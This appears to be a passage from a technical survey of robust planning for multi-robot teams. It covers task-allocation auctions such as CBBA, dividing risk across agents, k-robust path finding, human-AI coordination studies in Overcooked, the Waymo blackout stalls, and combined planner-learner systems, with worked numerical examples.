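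Some planning models add waiting that the task does not require. The multi-agent MDP extends an MDP to a team by giving it one joint state and one joint action. It assumes that all robots act in lockstep and that every action takes equally long. Street, Mansouri and Lacerda (2023) point out in their survey of multi-robot models that real action times vary and depend partly on the other robots. Suppose ten robots each carry out 20 actions, and each action takes 10 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. In lockstep they need 262 minutes on average, because they all wait for the slowest robot at every step. If each robot starts its next action as soon as it is ready, the last one finishes after about 214 minutes.

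### Models that leave out interactions

Joint models grow exponentially with the size of the team, as they do in Redding's missions. Planners therefore often assume that one robot's actions do not affect how another moves. The robots may still share a reward or a limited resource, but each has its own small model. Street and colleagues warn that these models are inaccurate when robots interact. Robots in the same corridor slow one another down, and a robot arm is more likely to drop an object if another robot restricts its movement.

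Suppose five robots must cross a building. A robot alone takes 10 seconds through a corridor or 14 by a detour, but each additional robot on a route slows everyone on it by 5 seconds. A planner that treats the robots as independent sends all five through the corridor and predicts that they will finish in 10 seconds. They take 30, so the expectation gap is 20 seconds. Sending three through the corridor and two by the detour takes 20 seconds, so the plan loss is 10. Trials with one robot would confirm the planner's model, because it is wrong only when robots share a route.

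If robots affect one another only in a few places, such as doorways, the planner can use a joint model there and separate models elsewhere. According to Street and colleagues, this is no simpler than a full joint model if interactions can happen anywhere, because the joint model then covers the whole environment.

In *Decision-Making under Uncertainty for Multi-Robot Systems*, Lacerda, Gautier and colleagues describe a planner that handles congestion by planning for one robot at a time. Each robot's model includes the probable positions of the robots that have already planned and ignores the rest. In the corridor example, the first robot chooses the corridor, the second finds the detour one second faster, and the others continue to alternate. This produces the best split, and the team finishes in 20 seconds. However, the first robot's predicted time is still 10 seconds, because its model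 leaves out the two robots that will follow it into the corridor. The method does not always find the best plan, although Lacerda and colleagues report good results in navigation problems.

Another way to shrink the model is to count the robots in each place without recording which robot is where. Ten robots in 20 places have about 10 trillion joint states, but only about 20 million if they are interchangeable. Counting works for goals such as monitoring an area, but not when robots have different destinations or battery levels.

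The teams in these tests were small. Lacerda and colleagues list a maximum of ten robots for both the congestion planner and the counting model. Their most detailed model, which keeps the full joint state, handled 20 robots, but only for simulating finished plans. Planning is harder when robots cannot observe one another's states. According to Street and colleagues, two methods that simplify this problem by planning with longer actions had not been shown, as of 2023, to work for more than about four robots.

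### Teammates as part of the model

A planner that controls only one member of a team has to predict what the others will do. In an example from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), an AI agent chooses a move because the right reply from its human partner would earn them 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the lowest score in the game. In a competitive example, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. Assuming perfect play therefore gives a lower limit on the score against an opponent and an upper limit on the score with a partner.

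Carroll and colleagues tested the effect in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver. They trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others in a small population of agents. A third type practised with a model of a human player, which imitated recordings of people playing together. They had about 16 recorded games for each of five kitchens, and used half for this model and half for a second one, which stood in for a person in the tests.

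The self-play agents did very well with their own copies and far worse with the simulated person. The score with a copy is in effect the promised value, so the difference between the two scores is an expectation gap caused by a wrong model of the teammate. The agents that had practised with the human model did much better with the simulated person, even though that model also differed from the person.

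Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model beat both other types in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of those types in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population), but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the other agents' habits. They excluded 41 games, many because the participant was not trying to cooperate. With all games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

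Much of the trouble came from private conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction, and kept colliding with people who did not. Self-play doesn't reveal this problem because all the agents share the same convention. Suppose each training run teaches robots to pass one another either on the left or on the right, with equal probability. Robots from the same run always pass safely, but robots from different runs block each other half the time.

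Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that recomputed the best joint plan after every action. It still did badly with the simulated person because each new plan assumed a perfect partner. A planner that instead used the imitation model got stuck in loops and did well only when its model matched the partner exactly.

Learning from human data also has limits. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a study of the game Overcooked as a test of cooperation, reports that in its trials the agents from 2019, including those trained with a human model, stalled even in the simplest kitchen. A person could make them stall by putting plates on several counters.

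Carroll and colleagues had suspected that an agent trained in many kitchens would have to learn more general habits. Jha and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that such training helps self-play agents work with new partners. But Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that it is not always enough. In one of their tasks, two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions handled new positions well but still formed private conventions. With a new partner and new positions, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

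To give an agent varied training partners, Zhang and colleagues first trained six partners by self-play in many environments and kept early versions of each as less skilled partners. They then trained a new agent with all of them. The agent also learned to predict the next state, which depends partly on the partner's next action. In a test with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens, this type of agent scored significantly higher than five others, four of which had trained in those kitchens. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. Zhang and colleagues note that the method is limited by how varied the training partners and environments are, so the agent could still have trouble with a person who plays unlike any of its training partners.

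### One cause, many failures

Suppose each robot has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, and an operator sends two so that one can replace the other. If the failures are independent, both robots fail 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each robot's risk comes from an event that disables every robot at once, both fail about 0.11% of the time, and adding more robots cannot bring the chance of losing all of them below 0.1%.

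A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected Waymo's whole fleet of driverless taxis there. Fortune (2025) reported that it left about 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) states in a filing to the state regulator that the cars had no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer, so some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

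Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to move it in the rest. The filing does not include a count of stops caused by dark traffic lights, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car. At a hearing three weeks earlier, its representative had acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

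Asking for confirmation is a cautious rule for a single car, but it relies on cars not all asking at once. Suppose 800 cars share a remote staff that can answer 40 requests per minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and cars wait little. In a power cut, each car might need an answer after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can answer each car only once every 20 minutes, so the average car drives for 10 minutes and waits for 10, and half the fleet is stopped at any time. With the same staff and 300 cars, at most 30 requests would arrive per minute even in a power cut, and the rule would seem to work well.

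These numbers are invented, but Waymo's explanation is similar. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also states that the confirmation rule dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power. In published comments to the regulator, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, asks for emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet.

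### Robust Markov games

A Markov game is an MDP with several agents. The next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward. In a robust Markov game, each agent also has its own uncertainty set and judges a joint policy by its worst-case value over that set. A robust Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can raise its own worst-case value by changing only its own policy.

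Such equilibria exist under standard conditions, but they can be hard to compute. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) cites a proof that the problem is PPAD-hard even for two players with opposite interests and uncertain rewards. No known algorithm is fast in every case, and researchers doubt that one exists. A single round of such a game would be an easy linear program if the rewards were certain, but under uncertainty the two players can plan for different errors, so their worst-case scores no longer add up to zero.

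The number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents, as *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) notes. Theorists therefore often aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator draws a joint action at random and tells each agent its part. No agent can do better in its worst case by deciding in advance to ignore the instructions.

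Even this weaker goal was expensive. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that earlier analyses either needed data for every joint action or allowed so little uncertainty that they might not give the desired robustness. Wang's algorithm avoids both problems for sets defined by total variation distance. With S states, H steps, at most A actions per agent and an allowed error of ε, it needs on the order of

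S · A · H⁵ · D⁴ / ε⁴

samples from a simulator, ignoring logarithmic factors. D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ, where ρ is the size of the smallest uncertainty set. An earlier bound by Shi and colleagues is S · H³ · D / ε² times the number of joint actions. The table compares the two formulas for 100 states, 10 steps, 5 actions per agent, ρ = 0.2 and ε = 1, where the highest possible score is 10.

| Agents | Earlier bound | Wang's bound |
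|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 million | 31 billion |
| 6 | 7.8 billion | 31 billion |
| 10 | 4.9 trillion | 31 billion |

The new bound is lower for seven or more agents but far higher for small teams, and 31 billion samples is a lot for a problem with 100 states. Both formulas are upper limits that leave out constants, so they show how data requirements grow rather than how much data a real team would use.

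The difficulty is that the result depends on whether a learner averages over a teammate's actions before or after taking the worst case. Suppose the teammate tosses a coin between two actions, one leading to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, and the uncertainty set allows half the probability to move. The worst cases for the two actions are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. If the learner averages first, the good state has a 50% chance, all of which the worst case can remove, so the value is 0. The learner therefore has to keep the results of different joint actions separate. Wang's algorithm does this by drawing a batch of samples for one joint action in each round, and every agent learns from the same batch.

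The protection covers errors in the transition probabilities but not mistakes about teammates. In an equilibrium, each agent assumes that the others will follow their parts, so the solution would not help an Overcooked agent whose partner has different habits. It also does not protect against a hostile teammate, which the others would have to detect during the mission.

### Checking that a team's strategy survives

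A designer may also want proof that a group of agents can reach a goal even when the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two companies on a river, each of which can treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its waste, the quality becomes high or low with equal probability. One company can therefore guarantee a 50% chance of high quality at the next step, whatever the other does. If every probability may be wrong by up to 5 percentage points, one company can guarantee only 45%, while the two together can still guarantee 95%.

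Errors can do less harm when they share a cause than when they vary separately. In another version of the example, an unknown x between 0 and 0.25 raises the chance of reaching high quality to 0.5 + x and lowers the chance of keeping it to 0.75 − x. A company acting alone can then guarantee a chance of at least 0.375 that the quality is high after two steps. If the two probabilities could vary separately over the same ranges, the guarantee would fall to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

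Berthon and colleagues determined how hard such guarantees are to check when agents have limited memory and observe only part of the state. If each probability can vary separately by a small amount, or if a fixed number of unknowns controls all the errors, the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ when the group's strategy is deterministic. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, and the hardest are probably harder than NP-complete problems. If the number of shared unknowns isn't fixed, the known upper limit on the difficulty is higher. By contrast, checking that a single agent reaches a target under every strategy takes polynomial time when each probability varies separately.

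These results are upper limits, so the true difficulty could be lower. But with unlimited memory and partial observation, no algorithm can answer the question in every case, even if the designer knows all the probabilities exactly. Berthon and colleagues consider it too early to implement such robust methods for multi-agent systems.

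## How can a team's plan be made robust before it starts?

Checking a team's strategy against every possible model error is usually too hard, so planners protect parts of the plan separately. For example, they can allow for delays when dividing up tasks, or leave room between robots whose routes cross.

### How CBBA divides the tasks

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced CBBA, the auction method used in several of the UAV missions described earlier. The agents alternate between two phases.

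In the first phase, each agent builds a list of tasks on its own. It tries every available task at every position in its route and calculates the marginal gain, which is how much the task would raise the agent's total score. It ignores tasks for which another agent has a higher bid, adds the task with the largest remaining gain, and records that gain as its bid. It repeats this until its list is full or no task is worth adding.

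In the second phase, neighbouring agents exchange their bids. An agent that has been outbid on a task gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated the gains from those later tasks on the assumption that it would also do the lost one. The two phases repeat until the bids stop changing.

For example, suppose UAV A is at the 0 km mark of a straight road and UAV B is at the 6 km mark. Task 1 is at 1 km, task 2 at 4 km, and task 3 at −3 km, on the other side of A. The UAVs fly 1 km per minute, and each task is worth 100 points minus 5 for every minute before a UAV reaches it. The tasks take no time to complete.

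| Bids | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, round 1 | 95 | 80 | 45 |
| B, round 1 | 75 | 90 | 55 |
| A, round 2 | 95 | no bid | 75 |
| B, round 2 | no bid | 90 | 55 |

In the first round, A adds tasks 1, 2 and 3 in that order. It would reach task 3 after 11 minutes, so it bids only 45. B adds task 2, then task 1, then task 3.

When they compare bids, A loses task 2, B loses task 1, and both give up task 3. In the second round, A can fly to task 3 directly after task 1 and arrive after 5 minutes, so it bids 75 and wins. A does tasks 1 and 3, B does task 2, and the total is 260 points, the most possible here. If A had kept its old bid of 45, B would have won task 3 and the total would have been 240.

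*Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (Ponda, 2012) gives an upper limit on the number of rounds. The limit is max(T, A × L) × D, where T is the number of tasks, A is the number of agents, L is the maximum list length, and D is the number of links a message must cross between the two most distant agents. In the example, the limit is six.

The final assignment is conflict-free, meaning no task goes to two agents, even if the agents have different information about the mission. Choi and colleagues also proved that the assignment scores at least half as much as the best possible one. These scores come from the agents' models, so the guarantee does not apply to what the team achieves in the true system.

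Agents that cannot communicate may still choose the same task. If the network splits into groups, Ponda's version gives each group a separate set of tasks to bid on.

The proofs require that a task's gain never increases as an agent's task list grows. Fuel use can break this condition when two tasks are close together but far from both UAVs. Once a UAV has added one task, the other takes almost no extra fuel, so its gain rises. If the UAVs start with different tasks, each one's bid on its second task can beat the other's earlier bid on that task. Both UAVs then give up both tasks, start again with the same bids, and never finish.

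Ponda uses a remedy that her colleague Luke Johnson proposed. An agent still chooses tasks by their true gains, but it never announces a bid higher than its previous one. If it bid 60 for the first task and would gain 90 from the second, it announces 60 for the second.

### How one delay affects every later task

Suppose a UAV has five tasks in a row. Their durations are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The UAV earns 100 points for a task if it finishes no more than 4 minutes behind schedule, and loses 100 points otherwise.

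| Task | Standard deviation of finishing time (minutes) | Chance of finishing too late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 9% | 82 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 17% | 65 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 22% | 56 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 25% | 50 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 28% | 45 |

The tasks are equally difficult, but the fifth is three times as likely to be late as the first because duration errors in the four tasks before it also affect when it finishes. A model with fixed 10-minute durations predicts 500 points for the list, but the true average is about 297, even though the model's average durations are exactly right.

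### Bids that allow for uncertainty

Ponda's robust version of CBBA keeps the auction but changes how agents calculate their scores. An agent draws many random sets of task durations and speeds, calculates the score of its whole route for each set, and summarises these scores in a single number. Its bid for a task is how much adding the task changes this number, so the bid includes the harm that the task could do to other tasks on the route.

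The summary of a plan's sampled scores can be the average, the worst score, or the score used in a chance constraint. With 1,000 samples and an allowed risk of 5%, the chance-constraint score is the 50th-lowest.

Suppose a UAV already has a task that earns 100 points if the UAV arrives on time and loses 100 if it arrives late. Another task on the way earns 30 points. This second task is usually quick, but 10% of the time it takes so long that the UAV arrives late for the 100-point task. The route with both tasks therefore scores 130 points 90% of the time and −70 otherwise.

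| Score used for the bid | Without the extra task | With the extra task | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average duration only | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| Expected value | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| Worst case | 100 | −70 | none |
| Chance constraint, 5% risk | 100 | −70 | none |
| Chance constraint, 15% risk | 100 | 130 | 30 |

Ordinary CBBA fits too many tasks into a route because it assumes, as in the first row, that a task of average duration leaves enough time for the other one.

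Sampling can also make the auction run forever. If an agent draws low speeds when it first values a task and high speeds the next time, the task's gain seems to increase. Even a tiny increase can start the cycle described above, so the robust version needs Johnson's remedy. The worst-case version can avoid sampling when the worst values are obvious, such as the longest durations and slowest speeds.

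### What the six-agent simulations found

Ponda tested these methods in 2012 with six simulated UAVs and up to 120 tasks. Half of the tasks had high rewards and very uncertain durations, 45% had medium rewards and less uncertain durations, and 5% had low rewards and fixed durations. The UAVs' speeds were also uncertain. The expected-value version used 10,000 samples to calculate each score.

Ordinary CBBA predicted a higher score and more completed tasks than the expected-value version, but achieved less on both. It assigned more tasks, and delays then pushed many of them outside their time windows. The expected-value version left more time between tasks, and its predictions were much closer to the results. When Ponda compared worst-case scores, the worst-case version scored highest by a wide margin, and each UAV's predicted and achieved scores were identical.

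In another test, half of the UAVs were fast but unpredictable and the other half were slower and steadier. Ordinary CBBA ignored the spread in speeds, so it predicted higher scores for the fast UAVs because their average speed was higher. In the simulations, the fast UAVs scored lower on average than the slow ones.

The robust planners used the same distributions of durations and speeds as the simulations, so the results show the benefit of using known uncertainty, not how well the planners would perform with wrong distributions. Researchers later extended another auction method, the Performance Impact algorithm, in a similar way for search-and-rescue missions.

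### Dividing the team's risk

A chance constraint usually applies to the team's total score, but in an auction each agent plans its own route. The team therefore has to convert the total risk into a limit for each agent.

Suppose six agents have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each agent exceeds 100 − 1.645 × 20 = 67.1 points with 95% probability. Adding these six lower bounds gives 403 points for the team. But the team's total has a mean of 600, and its standard deviation is only 20√6 ≈ 49 because good and bad results partly cancel. The team therefore exceeds 600 − 1.645 × 49 ≈ 519 points with 95% probability, and its chance of scoring less than 403 is only about 0.003%.

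To find the right limit for each agent, let z be the number of standard deviations below the mean that matches the team's allowed risk, and zᵢ the number for each agent. With n agents, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the guarantees match if

n(μ − zᵢσ) = nμ − zσ√n, so zᵢ = z/√n

For six agents and a team risk of 5%, zᵢ is 1.645/√6 = 0.67, which corresponds to a risk of about 25% per agent. Each agent then guarantees 86.6 points, and the six guarantees add up to 519.

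The limit affects which tasks the agents choose. Suppose each agent can also pick a safer route with a mean of 88 points and a standard deviation of 5. At a risk of 5%, the safer route guarantees 79.8 points, and the agents prefer it to the original one. At a risk of 25%, it guarantees 84.6 points, and they prefer the original. A team that takes only the safer routes averages 528 points, compared with 600 for the original routes, and has a 95% chance of exceeding 508 points, compared with 519.

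*Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (Ponda, Johnson and How, 2012) tested this adjustment in simulations with six agents and 60 tasks. When every agent planned with the full team's risk limit, the team took much less risk than allowed and scored lower. With the adjustment, the team's actual risk was closer to the limit, and its score matched that of a central planner that chose tasks one at a time.

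When the agents' standard deviations differ, Ponda and colleagues replace 1/√n with

√(σ₁² + … + σₙ²) / (σ₁ + … + σₙ)

If one agent accounts for all the uncertainty, this factor is 1 and each agent's limit equals the team's. The limit also depends on the shape of the score distribution. Ponda also derived a rule for scores that cluster near a maximum and have a long tail of bad results. For six agents and 5% team risk, it gives each agent a limit of about 19% instead of 25%.

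In her tests with two types of UAV, giving each type a different limit worked worse than giving all the UAVs the same limit. Some UAVs planned too boldly and others too cautiously.

### When the agents' errors are correlated

The 25% limit holds only if the agents' errors are independent. The table shows results for the same six agents when every pair of scores has the same correlation.

| Correlation | Chance of scoring below 519 | Score exceeded with 95% probability | Correct risk limit per agent |
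|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 519 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 486 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 449 | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 403 | 5% |

If one wind forecast is wrong for the whole team, some members' good results no longer offset others' bad ones. When results are perfectly correlated, the simple sum of 403 points is exactly the right total to promise, and a team that promises 519 falls short a quarter of the time.

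Adding up individual guarantees isn't always cautious, however. Suppose each of six agents independently scores 100 points 96% of the time and 0 otherwise. Each can guarantee 100 points at a risk of 5%, because it fails only 4% of the time. But the team scores 600 only 0.96⁶ ≈ 78% of the time. The calculation with normal distributions doesn't reveal this problem because normally distributed results spread smoothly around the average.

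The other two kinds of score are easier to add. The team's average score is the sum of the agents' averages, even if their errors are correlated. The sum of the agents' worst-case scores is always a lower limit on the team's score, but it may be lower than the team's true worst case if the agents' worst cases cannot all happen together.

Yang and Chakraborty's *Algorithm for Optimal Chance Constrained Linear Assignment* optimises the total payoff that the team achieves with a stated probability, so the risk does not have to be divided. The method covers teams in which each robot does at most one task, and it requires normally distributed payoffs with known means and variances.

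### Buying and selling risk

The limits so far concern the risk of a low score, but an operator may care more about the risk of a failure, such as a UAV hitting an obstacle. If the agents' individual failure risks add up to at most 1%, the chance that any of them fails is also at most 1%, even if their errors are correlated. If the failures are independent, the sum is only slightly higher than the true risk. For example, if six agents each have a 1% risk, the chance that at least one fails is 5.85%, and the sum is 6%.

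Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, proposed a market for dividing the total risk that the operator allows among the agents. Agents "buy" permission to take risks, and the price is set by tâtonnement: it rises when demand exceeds the allowed total and falls when demand is below it.

Suppose two UAVs share a risk allowance of 1 percentage point. Flying closer to obstacles saves fuel but adds risk. At a risk of r percentage points, the first UAV uses 9/r units of fuel and the second uses 1/r. Each UAV chooses the risk that minimises its fuel use plus a penalty for its risk.

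| Price per percentage point | Risk wanted by UAV 1 | Risk wanted by UAV 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

At a risk price of 16, the UAVs' total demand for risk equals the allowance, and they use 12 + 4 = 16 units of fuel. Splitting the risk equally would have used 18 + 2 = 20 units. Each UAV needs to share only how much risk it would take at each price, not its full model.

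The market works well here because each additional unit of risk saves less fuel than the one before. If a UAV has only two possible routes, its demand for risk jumps at a certain price, so there may be no price at which the team uses exactly its allowance.

*Robust, goal-directed plan execution with bounded risk* (Ono, 2012) builds this method into a planner for teams. A user can tell the planner, for example, to reach A through B within 30 minutes with less than a 0.001% chance of failure. This limit is only as reliable as the model of random disturbances, and such a small probability depends on events too rare to appear in most flight records.

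### Guarantees for teams whose robots can fail

A plan can also specify what the other robots should do if one breaks down. *Verified Multi-Robot Planning Under Uncertainty* (Faruq, 2021) models each robot as a Markov decision process (MDP) and describes the mission in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express requirements such as "eventually visit room 2 and never enter room 5". The planner then calculates how many tasks the team will complete on average, accounting for robot failures.

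Suppose two robots have two tasks each, and on every attempt a robot has a 10% chance of breaking down permanently before it finishes the task. If the division of tasks is fixed, the team completes 3.42 of the four tasks on average, and all four 66% of the time. If a surviving robot can take over unfinished tasks, these figures rise to 3.83 tasks and 92%.

Faruq developed three ways to plan for such teams. The first searches the joint model by sampling. The second divides the tasks by auction and then plans for each robot, which is simpler but separates two decisions that affect each other. The third allocates tasks and plans at the same time, taking the robots one after another in a smaller model. All three can reallocate tasks when a robot fails.

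The calculated average is correct only if the failure probabilities are correct. If the true probability of a breakdown in the example is 20%, the team with reallocation completes only 3.41 tasks on average. Unlike a worst-case score, the average also does not guarantee the result of any particular mission.

### Leaving room between robots

Robots can still collide on the way to their tasks, even when the tasks are divided well. In multi-agent path finding, a planner gives each robot a route through a network of locations, with a scheduled time for every step. Two robots may not occupy the same location at the same time or swap places along the same link. An ordinary plan satisfies these rules only if every robot is on time.

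A k-robust plan stays free of collisions if each robot is delayed by up to k steps in total. The planner leaves at least k + 1 steps between the scheduled times of any two robots at the same location. For example, if k is 2 and one robot is due at a doorway at step 10, the next can be scheduled there no earlier than step 13. Even if the first robot is two steps late, it will have left by then. If k is at least 1, this spacing also prevents two robots from swapping places, because the same robot must go first at both ends of the link.

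The drawback is lower throughput, since at most one robot can pass through a location every k + 1 steps. The table shows this reduction for 20 robots that must all use one doorway. It also gives the chance that no robot is delayed by more than k steps if each makes a 100-step trip with an independent 1% chance of a one-step delay at each step.

| k | Step at which the last robot passes | Chance that no robot exceeds k delays |
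|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | less than 0.1% |
| 1 | 39 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 58 | 19% |
| 3 | 77 | 69% |
| 5 | 115 | 99% |

The last column shows how often the guarantee covers the whole mission. The chance of avoiding a collision can be higher, because a robot can exceed the limit without colliding with another. Delays add up over a long trip, so k-robust plans suit short trips, or robots that replan before their delays reach the limit.

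Robustness also adds an unusual amount of time at the doorway. If robots would normally pass only every ten steps, a k of up to 9 adds no time. In a warehouse, the added time therefore depends on how busy the shared corridors are.

### Keeping the planned order

Robots that can communicate can follow the plan's order at each location instead of a timetable. Each robot enters a location only after the robot before it in the plan has left, which prevents collisions however long the delays are.

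The rule could leave robots waiting for one another forever, but a 1-robust plan prevents this. In such a plan, each robot is due to leave a location at an earlier step than the next robot is due to move in. The robot with the earliest remaining move therefore never has to wait, because any robot ahead of it must already have left. At least one robot can always move, unless it has broken down.

Suppose the 20 robots have a 1-robust plan for the doorway, and each has an independent 10% chance of arriving 10 steps late. If they keep the planned order, the last robot passes at step 39 if everyone is on time and at step 49 otherwise. Spacing alone, without communication, needs k = 10 to allow for the same delays, and the last robot is then scheduled for step 210.

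Keeping the robots in order has its own drawback, because one late robot holds up every robot behind it. On average, the robots pass the doorway 6 steps late, although their own delays average only 1 step. The last robot has an 88% chance of being late itself or held up by a robot ahead of it.

Extra space in the timetable lets the robots catch up. With k = 3 and the same rule, a robot that is 10 steps late delays the next four by 8, 6, 4 and 2 steps and the others not at all. The average delay falls to 2.5 steps. But the timetable itself is slower, so the average robot now passes at about step 41 instead of step 26, which makes the tighter plan better for this doorway.

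Another option is to let punctual robots go ahead of a late one. Changing the order at one location can cause a deadlock elsewhere, for example if two robots enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends. The robots therefore have to check that the new order does not create a cycle in which each robot waits for the next.

### Safety and score guarantees

The word "robust" covers very different guarantees. CBBA's conflict-free assignments, for example, prevent two UAVs from taking the same task but not from colliding.

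| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| CBBA | No task goes to two agents | The agents can communicate, and announced bids do not increase as a list grows |
| Expected-value bids | No minimum score | The distributions are right, so that the predicted average is accurate |
| Worst-case bids | A minimum score | All durations and speeds stay within the assumed ranges |
| Chance-constrained bids | Approximately, a minimum score with a stated probability | The distributions are right and the agents' errors are independent |
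| Ono's risk market | A limit on the chance of failure | The model of disturbances is right |
| Faruq's team plans | An average number of completed tasks | The failure probabilities are right |
| k-robust paths | No collisions between robots | No robot is more than k steps late or leaves its route |
| Order-preserving execution | No collisions between robots | Robots stay on their routes and know when the one ahead has left |

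The last two methods rely on fewer numbers for safety than Ono's market does. Neither needs the probability of a delay, and the order rule does not need a delay's maximum length either. However, a false message that a location is free can cause a collision, and a robot that breaks down in a doorway blocks every robot behind it.

Combining methods can create new errors. Ponda notes that task planners usually estimate travel times from simplified paths, such as straight lines. If the robots then follow an order rule, they may have to wait for one another. In the doorway example, this waiting adds about 5 steps to the average trip. A bid that includes only a robot's own delays omits those steps, so the auction can again overestimate the team's performance.

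## How can agents correct a wrong model while they act?

A plan that allows for uncertainty still depends on the ranges and probabilities the planner assumed, and these can be wrong too. Once a mission starts, the agents can compare each prediction with what happens. They can then correct the model, avoid actions whose outcomes it predicts wrongly, or switch to a different model.

### A planner, a learner and a risk check

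A learning program can find good actions without a model, but only by trying bad ones as well. Geramifard and colleagues give the example of a learner that sends UAVs with little fuel to remote places just to find out what happens. A planner can rule out such flights in advance, but if its model is wrong, it makes the same mistake on every mission. Their intelligent cooperative control architecture (iCCA) combines the two. Each step works as follows:

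1. The planner supplies a baseline action.
2. The learner may propose another action. Its chance of doing so rises with the number of times the team has followed the planner in the same state. If this chance reaches 100% after 20 visits, for example, it is 25% after five.
3. A risk check simulates the proposal several times in the model. Each run starts with the proposed action and then follows the planner's policy. The estimated risk is the share of runs that reach a forbidden state, such as an empty tank in mid-air.
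4. If the estimated risk is below a set limit, the UAV carries out the proposal. Otherwise it takes the baseline action.
5. The learner updates its estimates with the result, whichever action the UAV took.

The learner is SARSA, a standard method that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

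Here r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the earlier estimate.

In *Model Estimation Within Planning and Learning*, Geramifard, Redding and colleagues simulated each proposal five times and set the risk limit at 20%. One failure in five runs puts the estimated risk at that limit, so a proposal passes only if all five runs succeed. A proposal therefore passes 77% of the time if its risk in the model is 5%, 33% of the time if it is 20%, and 8% of the time if it is 40%.

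The limit also applies to each proposal separately, so the risk of the whole mission can exceed it. If a UAV carries out two proposals that each add a 15% risk, the total is 28%. The planner's own actions go ahead without any check.

### Re-estimating the model

In the first version of iCCA, the model is fixed. If it overestimates the risk of an action, the risk check keeps rejecting that action, and the team never finds out that the action is safe.

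The adaptive version updates the model after every step. In the experiments, the model had one unknown number, the share of moves that go wrong. The starting estimate was 40% and counted as much as 100 observed moves, so the estimate is

(40 + moves that went wrong) / (100 + all moves)

If 5% of moves really go wrong, this falls below 25% after about 75 moves. At that point the planner switched from a cautious plan to a bold one. The learner then had to watch the new plan for a while before making proposals again.

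The planner and the risk check have to use the same model. Every simulated run ends with the planner's policy, so if that policy is dangerous under the updated model, nearly every proposal looks dangerous too. The team would then keep following the outdated plan.

In the grid with two goals described earlier, where the wind disturbed 20% of moves, the adaptive version needed 4,000 steps to perform as well as fixed-model iCCA and SARSA did after 8,000. All three eventually reached the same level, so the better model reduced the experience needed but did not improve the final policy.

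### The two-UAV experiment

The larger test, from 2012, used the two-UAV mission described earlier, with a 5% chance on each leg that a UAV would burn fuel without moving. The bold planner is the ordinary version of CBBA from the earlier comparison, and the cautious planner is the cautious version. The learning methods trained for 100,000 steps.

| Method | Average score | Share of the optimum | Crash rate |
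|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 16 | 53% | 84% |
| Cautious planner | 358 | 75% | 0.2% |
| Bold planner | 452 | 81% | 26% |
| iCCA with a fixed model | 468 | 82% | 24% |
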